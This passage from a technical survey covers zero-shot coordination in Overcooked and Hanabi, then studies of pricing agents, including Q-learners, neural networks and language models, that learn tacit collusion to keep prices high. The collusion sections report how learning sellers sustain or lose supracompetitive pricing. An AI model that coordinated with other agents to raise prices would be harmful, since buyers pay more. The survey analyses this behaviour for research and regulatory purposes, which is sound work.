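Another way to avoid the preview is to vary the environment. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) trained teams in self-play across a wide range of layouts, then tested the agents with new partners in new layouts.

They began with a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid with two goal cells, each the same distance from both agents. Every step costs 1, and the agents earn 3 while they occupy different goals. In one fixed layout, self-play agents learned a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and failed with partners that had learned the reverse. Agents that instead trained with random starting and goal positions, and never saw the test layout, earned 0.931 of the maximum with strangers. An agent that responded perfectly would spend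 three steps reaching its goal and then gain 2 per step for the other 97, which comes to

(97 × 2 − 3) / 200 = 0.955.

This result complicates the reasoning behind state augmentation. "Red up, blue down" and its mirror image are clearly clashing conventions, yet training on more positions with a single partner almost eliminated the failures. A plausible reason is that a fixed route no longer worked, so each agent had to watch where the other was going. When agents can see the whole grid and have time to react, as they do here, training on more states can teach them to resolve a clash. Better cross-play therefore doesn't prove that there was no clash to begin with. The same could be true of Coordination Ring, where Gessler and colleagues suspect that two equally good strategies cause the gap.

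For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained agents for three billion steps on generated kitchens, excluding the game's five original ones, and tested agents from different runs together in those five. These agents outscored three kinds of agent that had trained in the test kitchens. One kind was trained with E3T, a method that adds randomness to one partner's actions during training and learns to predict what the partner will do. In 100 further kitchens that none of the agents had seen, the E3T agents scored zero.

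Jha and colleagues recognised that their agents might coordinate only because every run had learned the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. They therefore also paired agents trained by different methods, and analysed which method a player should choose to score well with the others. The analysis favoured training across many kitchens, with or without some final practice in the test kitchen. In games with 80 people, the agents scored lower than E3T, but they collided with their partners less often and people rated them as more adaptable.

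This is stronger evidence about coverage than state augmentation provides in one respect, because neither the test partners nor the test kitchens were used in training. The training was also broader, because no sequence of moves turns one kitchen into another. The agents therefore practised well outside the states that any single kitchen allows, and they may have learned general habits such as keeping out of a partner's way.

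The convention a team adopts also depends on which states it can visit without penalty. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a method that penalises chosen states while training a set of partners. Each penalty pushes the partners towards a different convention, and the main agent learns to work with all of them. The paper reports that this method achieved the highest cross-play scores of those it compared in the original Overcooked.

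### Kitchens where only one cook knows the recipe

In the original Overcooked kitchens, each cook sees everything, so with enough training it can work out what to do from what it sees. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to make this information insufficient. Each cook sees only its surroundings, the starting positions can vary, and the game picks a recipe at random. In the main test kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe. A correct dish earns 20 points, and a wrong one can lose 20.

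In the layout called Grounded Coordination Simple, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, which deducts 5 points. Teams in self-play learn to avoid the deduction by using a private signal, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the counter between them. When the cook is paired with a partner it has not trained with, the same signal may lead to a series of wrong dishes, which is how scores become negative.

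Gessler and colleagues compared four training methods: ordinary self-play, state augmentation, other-play with randomly relabelled ingredients, and *fictitious co-play*. Fictitious co-play first trains a pool of teams in self-play, keeping copies from several stages of training, then trains a new agent to do well with everyone in the pool. The new agent thus trains with partners of varying skill and different habits. Each cell in the table gives an agent's score with its own partner, then its score with an unfamiliar partner.

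| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 | 64, 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164, −12 | 165, −16 | 121, −9 | 86, 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 | 35, 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194, −30 | 137, −12 | 175, −11 | 95, 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 | 22, 1 |
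| Demo Cook Wide | 195, 40 | 192, 60 | 162, 62 | 45, 13 |

In Grounded Coordination Simple, agents trained with augmentation scored 173 points lower with a partner they had not trained with than with their own partner. Even the 38-point improvement in average score, from −55 to −17, could easily be chance. The scores of individual pairs had standard deviations of 124 and 115, so treating the ten runs as independent gives the two averages standard errors of about 39 and 36 points.

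Starting episodes from strangers' positions can't teach a cook what a stranger's signal means. Suppose half the teams leave an onion on the counter to request onion soup, and half leave one to request broccoli soup. A saved state contains both the onion and the true recipe, so a cook that trains on many such states learns that the onion doesn't predict the recipe. The cook then continues the episode with its own partner and learns their private code. It still misreads half the strangers, even after seeing every arrangement of the counter.

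In the Demo Cook layouts, the informed cook can show which ingredient is needed by putting it in a shared pot, a signal that requires no prior agreement. In the simple version, augmentation raised a team's score with partners it had not trained with from 36 to 112, the largest gain on any of the six layouts. Practice in unfamiliar states seems to help most when their meaning is clear without prior agreement. The wide version fits this pattern less well, since augmentation added only 20 points there.

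The two sets of experiments differed in more than hidden information. The OvercookedV2 agents had recurrent networks, while the augmentation procedure saves states of the kitchen. An agent that starts in the middle of a game therefore presumably lacks the memories it would have formed by playing up to that point. This could explain some of the weakness of augmentation in OvercookedV2.

Fictitious co-play did best with strangers in Grounded Coordination Simple, but its agents scored 64 with their own partners, less than half of what self-play agents scored. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the pool was too small. They also note that a fictitious co-play agent never trains with another agent like itself, so even the test with its own partner puts it in an unfamiliar situation. In Demo Cook Simple, the method averaged 22 with an agent's own partner and 1 with strangers. This 21-point gap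 is small because neither pairing delivered much soup, so it isn't evidence of good compatibility.

Strangers can still cooperate in these kitchens. Chirra and colleagues tested programs written by nine language models on this benchmark, and each model's programs averaged between 82 and 137 with strangers in Grounded Coordination Simple. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the informed cook presses the button when the pot needs a new batch or when its partner adds the wrong ingredient, and the partner remembers the recipe after the display goes dark. The Test-Time layouts have no such button, but in some programs the cooks work out a code during the game. The informed cook leaves a marker, watches which ingredient its partner adds, and reuses the markers that produced the right dish. Training in more kitchens would help an agent only if it also learned to test its partner's responses in this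 way.

### Strangers' positions without strangers' codes

Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well on the Grounded Coordination layouts but didn't test it. An off-belief agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them. Usually π₀ acts at random, so in the cat-and-dog game Bob learns nothing from the light and can only guess. If Alice gives up some reward to show Bob the animal, he knows the answer regardless of how she chose that action, so agents in separate training runs all have an incentive to settle on this solution.

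The full method builds a ladder of policies. Level 1 assumes that past actions were random, level 2 assumes that they came from level 1, and so on. In Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, a *belief network* looks at everything a player has observed and proposes a hand that the player might hold if the lower-level policy had made all the moves so far. The algorithm then imagines the player's next action a and the partner's reply with that hand, and moves its estimate of the action's value towards

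r + γr′ + γ² max Q(a″ | h″),

where r and r′ are the rewards for the two moves, and the last term is the value of the player's best action a″ after the imagined history h″.

The belief network is trained on one policy's games but has to work in another's. Random Hanabi players soon make the three mistakes that end a game, so their games are short. Level 1 players reach about 20 points, in long games unlike any the network was trained on. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem and a similar one that arises when the trained agent plays with an unfamiliar partner.

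The obvious remedy would be to train on the other policy's games, but then the network would also absorb that policy's habits, such as hinting "green" only when the green card is playable. Cui and colleagues' solution takes positions from one policy and interpretations from another:

1. Let the other policy play, so that the game reaches positions typical of that policy.
2. At each step, replace the player's true hand with one that the belief network proposes, as if the original policy had played so far.
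3. Let the original policy make the next move from this imagined situation, and train the belief network on the result.

This method is called off-team belief learning. A companion method, off-team off-belief learning, trains the agent's own policy in a similar way. The agent plays alongside a different partner and learns only on its own turns, but still interprets the partner's moves through the belief network. Unlike state augmentation, which takes only the positions that unfamiliar agents reach, off-team learning has an unfamiliar partner play during training and filters out its conventions.

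In a harder version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three, the ordinary belief network often proposed impossible hands. When Cui and colleagues removed the check that normally rejects such hands, the ordinary network produced a possible hand at 83 per cent of steps, compared with over 99.5 per cent for the off-team version. Level 1 agents trained with the ordinary network scored 16.71 in cross-play, while those trained with the off-team version scored 21.15.

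The next table gives cross-play scores in standard Hanabi. The last column gives the scores with an added belief network that was also trained on more varied games. The brackets show the gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a percentage of the maximum score.

| Level | Off-belief learning | Off-team off-belief learning | With broader belief training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.50 (0.42) | 21.31 (0.19) | 21.61 (0.32) |
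| 2 | 23.75 (0.46) | 23.72 (0.17) | 23.78 (0.21) |
| 3 | 24.10 (0.41) | 24.10 (0.17) | 24.22 (0.17) |
| 4 | 24.03 (0.91) | 24.22 (0.21) | 24.29 (0.16) |
| 5 | 23.99 (1.28) | 24.24 (0.12) | 24.30 (0.16) |

Ordinary off-belief agents stopped improving after level 3 and their gap tripled, while the off-team agents kept improving. The amounts are small, since 1.28 per cent of 25 points is about a third of a point. Off-belief learning had already removed most private codes, leaving little for better coverage to fix.

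Cui and colleagues treat the gap as a proxy for how unfamiliar the test positions are, whereas others usually read it as a measure of clashing conventions. Both unfamiliar positions and clashing conventions could contribute to their result, because every level above the first builds on the conventions of the level below, and separate runs could build on them differently.

Forkel and colleagues used high-entropy IPPO to raise the best cross-play score in two-player Hanabi from 24.30 to 24.45. Their method needs no belief network. A run took over 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with over 240 hours for their own version of off-belief learning up to level 6.

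Cui and colleagues also tried their method on partners from outside the family. They took 3,200 recorded games by a bot trained to imitate human players and mixed them into the training of a new off-belief agent. Its average score with that bot rose from 16.19 to 16.64. Over 5,000 games, the agent itself lost 473 by playing a final wrong card, down from 663. It still scored about seven points less with the bot than with agents from other runs of its own algorithm. Some of that shortfall may be due to positions that the 3,200 games don't cover. Much of it is to be expected from an agent trained to ignore anything its partner means by a hint beyond the literal facts about the cards.

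## Pricing simulations: tacit collusion tested off its usual path

Economists have run many of the same tests on simulated sellers. Two pricing agents trained in the same market can learn to keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. As with a cooperative team, it is unclear whether each agent has learned a strategy of its own or a routine that works only with the rival it trained with. The answer matters to regulators because many economists use the word "collusion" only for high prices that sellers enforce by punishing anyone who undercuts them.

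### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the market that much of the later research uses. Two firms sell similar products and choose their prices at the same moment, period after period. If firm i charges pᵢ, it sells the quantity

qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [ Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ],

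where the sum runs over both firms, and it earns the profit

πᵢ = (pᵢ − cᵢ) qᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the quality of firm i's product, cᵢ is the cost of making one unit, and a₀ is the appeal of buying from neither firm. Buyers switch to the cheaper product more readily when μ is smaller. In the standard version, both firms have a = 2 and c = 1, while μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

With these values the competitive price is about 1.47. When both firms charge it, each earns 0.223, and neither can raise its profit for the period by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each product. But if both firms charge 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.66, that firm earns 0.41 for the period and its rival earns 0.20.

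Each agent learns by Q-learning, the method from which DQN descends, but with a table instead of a network. It can charge any of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and it remembers only the two prices from the previous period. The table therefore has 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, each an estimate of discounted future profit. After charging price p in state s, earning π and arriving in state s′, the agent changes a single entry:

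Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

The learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Agents choose prices at random at first, then less and less often. In the main experiment, about 2 per cent of choices are still random after a million periods. Training stops once neither agent's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain,

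Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after training, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The trained pairs averaged 0.85.

### Why a price drop looked like punishment

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to undercut the other for one period, then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival cut its price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, undercutting reduced the forced agent's long-run profit.

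Those are the effects one would expect of a deterrent, and other results also suggested that the agents were punishing price cuts. Agents with no memory, which can't punish a rival, priced close to the competitive level. After a small undercut, both prices fell below the forced price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

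### The same test on 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in this market for two million steps each, froze them and examined what they had learned. Their collusion index uses prices instead of profits:

CI = (p̄ − pᴺ) / (pᴹ − pᴺ).

The pairs averaged 0.668, or a price of about 1.775. Two sellers who both charge that price have a profit gain of about 0.87, so these pairs colluded about as much as the original ones.

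The published pattern reappeared after a forced undercut. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level in 1,006 pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival. The rival still cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. They credit Epivent and Lambin with finding this first.

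They also traced where prices go from every possible starting state. Two frozen agents always respond to the same two prices in the same way, and there are only 225 combinations of prices, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 starting states led to the same outcome. Prices in these pairs recover from any disturbance, so their recovery after an undercut does not show that the agents recognise undercutting. Even pairs of agents with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained pairs.

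Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result, with prices returning to their long-run level from every state in 92 per cent of sessions. They took this as evidence that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. Overshooting can occur even when a table leads to the same final outcome from every state, because neighbouring entries need not be similar and prices can therefore fall before they rise.

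But a strategy can punish undercutting even if it also responds to price rises and leads to the same outcome from any starting point. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 if their prices matched last period, and 1.47 otherwise. Prices then return to 1.925 within two periods from any state, and a price rise triggers the same drop as a price cut. The rule still deters undercutting, because the best cut gains 0.07 in the first period and loses 0.11 in the next, after discounting. Longer series of deviations are also unprofitable. Determining whether a learned strategy is a deterrent therefore requires calculating what a seller would earn by deviating from it.

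### The undercut that fails and the plan that pays

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that the one-period undercut doesn't pay. In 946 pairs (92 per cent), the agent forced to undercut lost more in the following periods than it gained at first. However, that test makes the agent go straight back to its old strategy, while a seller looking for more profit could keep deviating.

Once the rival's strategy is fixed, finding an agent's most profitable plan, or best response, is a single-agent problem with 225 states, small enough to solve exactly. The best response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average and by 93.7 per cent at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their rival, and in only one pair did both agents do so.

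To see how both results can hold, suppose two sellers each charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 per period. If one undercuts for a single period, a short price war wipes out the gain. Suppose the rival's table also contains an entry left over from early in training, which makes the rival charge 1.89 again whenever it last charged 1.89 and the other seller charged 1.66. A seller that steers prices into that state can stay there and earn 0.40 per period, which soon makes up for the price war. An agent that undercuts for one period and then reverts to its old strategy never reaches that state.

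Such entries persist because the two agents stop visiting most states as they set fewer prices at random, so the estimates for those states stay close to their starting values or rest on a few old samples. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither agent tries the profitable deviations. The agents' routine keeps them from gathering the experience that would correct it, much as in policy confounding.

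They tested this account by dividing the same price range more finely, which spreads the same exploration over more states. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Some of that decline may reflect unfinished training, since every pair trained for two million steps regardless of table size. Calvano and colleagues trained until strategies stabilised, and their agents still had a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices.

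The two papers disagree most sharply about how exploitable the agents are. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their sessions both agents played best responses along their usual path, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that calculation considered only one-step changes. But Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which should include longer plans. Their explanation, that only one-step changes were considered, may therefore not resolve the conflict.

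Differences in training may explain some of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent, still far above 0.2 per cent, but five pairs is a very small sample. Finding out how much deterrence the original agents had learned would require running the exact calculation on hundreds of pairs trained in the original way.

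### Frozen sellers with new rivals

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen agents from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The lower figure is an average over 2,000 random pairings, each started from all 225 states.

The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had converged to the same price, so a difference in learned prices can't explain the fall. Two agents that have each learned to repeat the same constant price will keep charging it together until something disturbs them, because each agent's table assigns that price to that state. The failure must then come from the other starting states, where each agent's route back to high prices depended on its old partner's moves. Differences between the agents' routes could explain the failure, and so could a lack of practice in those states.

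*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) reported a similar collapse in a version with 20 prices and several levels of production cost. Agents paired with a rival trained with a different random seed earned roughly competitive profits on average. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the profit index fell by 72 per cent, calculated with the formula Lanctot and colleagues use for joint-policy correlation.

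### Why seeing less made collusion more robust

Eschenbaum and colleagues then trained agents that could see only their own last price. These agents learned to earn high profits only in some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs. But whether their training profits were high or low, they kept almost all of them when matched with new rivals.

Eschenbaum and colleagues explain that an agent with fewer possible strategies is less able to overfit to one rival. An agent that sees both its own price and its rival's has 20 × 20 = 400 states, most of which reflect how that particular rival behaved. An agent that sees only its own price has 20 states and visits each of them far more often during exploration.

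Another, more mechanical reason is that a frozen agent that sees only its own last price follows a price sequence that no rival can alter. If its table maps 1.50 to 1.65, 1.65 to 1.80, and 1.80 to itself, it will end up at 1.80 whoever it faces. Its profits still depend on the rival's price, but two agents of this kind cannot change each other's prices.

Ignoring its rival's prices also makes the agent easy to exploit, since a rival could undercut it indefinitely without provoking a response. Its high prices therefore can't be sustained by punishment. Like the open-loop StarCraft teams, it is robust to some changes only because its actions don't depend on them.

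Removing an input therefore helps only when the agents can do the task without it. In the lane example, if Bob can't see Alice's lane, he has to remember the signal, which is what the designer wants. But in Overcooked, a cook who can't see the other cook will keep bumping into them.

### High prices where punishment is impossible

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested whether high prices need punishment. They trained groups of four agents in a version of the same market. Some agents kept one partner throughout training, while others got a randomly chosen partner after each episode. In half of the runs, the agents couldn't see their rival's prices. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table effectively set the price.

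Keeping the same partner raised the profit gain by 0.27 on average. The effect was just as large when rivals' prices were hidden. In that case, agents with a permanent partner averaged 0.53 and those with changing partners 0.23, while random pricing would have earned 0.38. These profits cannot depend on the threat of punishment, because agents can't punish a price cut they can't see. Arslan and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but all ten differences between matched runs were in the same direction.

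They then froze the agents and swapped their permanent partners. The profit gain fell by 0.33 when agents could see each other's prices and by only 0.02 when they couldn't, which fits the result with restricted inputs.

Results are harder to interpret when sellers can see each other's prices. A seller that always picks the most profitable reply to its rival's last price will also lower its price after an undercut, even if it has not learned to punish. In tests where the rival could detect the cut, this ordinary reply accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment. The evidence was too weak to show whether keeping the same partner strengthened the rest. Some of the remainder may be learned punishment, but measuring it by the price drop alone greatly overstates it.

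Arslan and colleagues favour an explanation of how prices could rise without threats that Banchio and Mantegazza call *spontaneous coupling*. When one agent happens to try a high price, the other earns more from whatever price it is charging at that moment. If the same two agents keep meeting, their value estimates can drift upwards together. About half of the predictions Arslan and colleagues derived from this idea came out in the expected direction, so the mechanism is plausible but far from established.

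Some proposed remedies are still based on the view that threats of punishment sustain collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), for example, presents a method that targets these threats. Such a method would have no threats to target in markets where agents can't see each other's prices.

### What happens if learning continues

Calvano and colleagues never claimed that their agents would collude with agents they had not trained with. When they re-paired trained agents, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and they described the coordination as almost completely specific to the pair. This drop is consistent with the later result with frozen agents, since two sellers with a price index of 0.134 would have a profit gain of about 0.22.

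Unlike Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they let the agents keep learning. Profits soon rose again, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower level of collusion. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return when their agents kept learning, though it took many periods.

The agents may have recovered quickly because they had kept something useful from their first partnership. But Calvano and colleagues had also switched off random pricing, which by itself lets agents settle sooner. Comparing these agents with untrained ones that learn without random pricing would help separate the two effects.

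Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would choose agents that recover in this way. In their simulations, each firm picks a type of pretrained agent and sets how fast it keeps learning. Frozen agents from separate runs could earn less than under competition. With continued learning and equal costs, agents that were sensible choices against each other reached about 50 to 70 per cent of the possible profit gain within 10,000 periods, or roughly three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When one firm had lower costs, it did better by competing, and collusion did not last.

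So freezing an agent shows what behaviour it carries into a new pairing, but it doesn't predict prices in a market where agents keep learning. The audit also doesn't cast doubt on the high prices, which reappear reliably within trained pairs. Buyers pay them whether or not a threat of retaliation sustains them.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network shares its parameters across states, so it might respond more consistently than a table that mixes stale entries with well-trained ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses neural networks trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that did best in the relay tests with simulated robots. The agents could charge any price in a continuous range and trained for about 50,000 periods, whereas Q-learning needs around a million.

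Their profit gains averaged about 0.30, less than the 0.40 that random pricing would earn. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests. This is weak evidence of punishment by itself, because the share was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. At competitive prices, an undercut loses money even if the rival does not respond.

In the runs where undercutting failed, the rival cut its price briefly and both prices then rose step by step. Frick maps one run in detail and finds two points where prices settle, one high and one near the competitive price. Prices return to the high point after a small deviation but settle at the low one after a large deviation. These agents' response thus depends on the deviation, which could not happen in the 914 Q-learning pairs with a single outcome. Frick did not compute the best long-run deviation,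 but most of the undercuts that failed for one period also failed when repeated for five.

In the same market, by contrast, PPO reached a profit gain above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Such agents would probably keep charging high prices when paired with new rivals, but a rival that undercut them could exploit them. Frick leaves re-pairing to future work, so it is not yet known whether the SAC agents' more selective responses would survive a change of partner.

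*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two copies of a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, began to collude steadily after 195 rounds on average. When the same model faced a Q-learning agent that had trained with another Q-learner, steady collusion never emerged. The language model tried to establish cooperative prices, but the Q-learner did not respond. The Q-learner had never trained with such a partner, but the two agents differ in so many other ways that unfamiliarity may not be the main cause.

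### How far sellers resemble a team

Brittle coordination benefits buyers because it lowers prices, so it might be worth causing deliberately. Arslan and colleagues point out that an online marketplace that decides who trades with whom could do this by repeatedly changing the pairings. They did not model the cost, and when prices were visible, the benefit shrank as training went on.

The sellers also differ from the teams in a Dec-POMDP because each pursues its own profit. When two strangers fail to collude, prices tend to fall towards the competitive level, where each seller does the best it can against the other. Two cooks who fail to coordinate have no such fallback and deliver less soup. An 80 per cent fall in the collusion index is therefore weak evidence of how much a team with a shared reward would lose.

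The incentives to find a better plan differ too. A seller's profitable deviation usually comes at its partner's expense, and the partner may learn to resist it. In a team, any change by one member that raises its own reward raises everyone's, so if one member of a frozen team could improve its reward by 17.5 per cent by changing its plan alone, the team would just be badly trained. Sellers and teammates are more alike in their experience, since both stop visiting most states as their routines settle.
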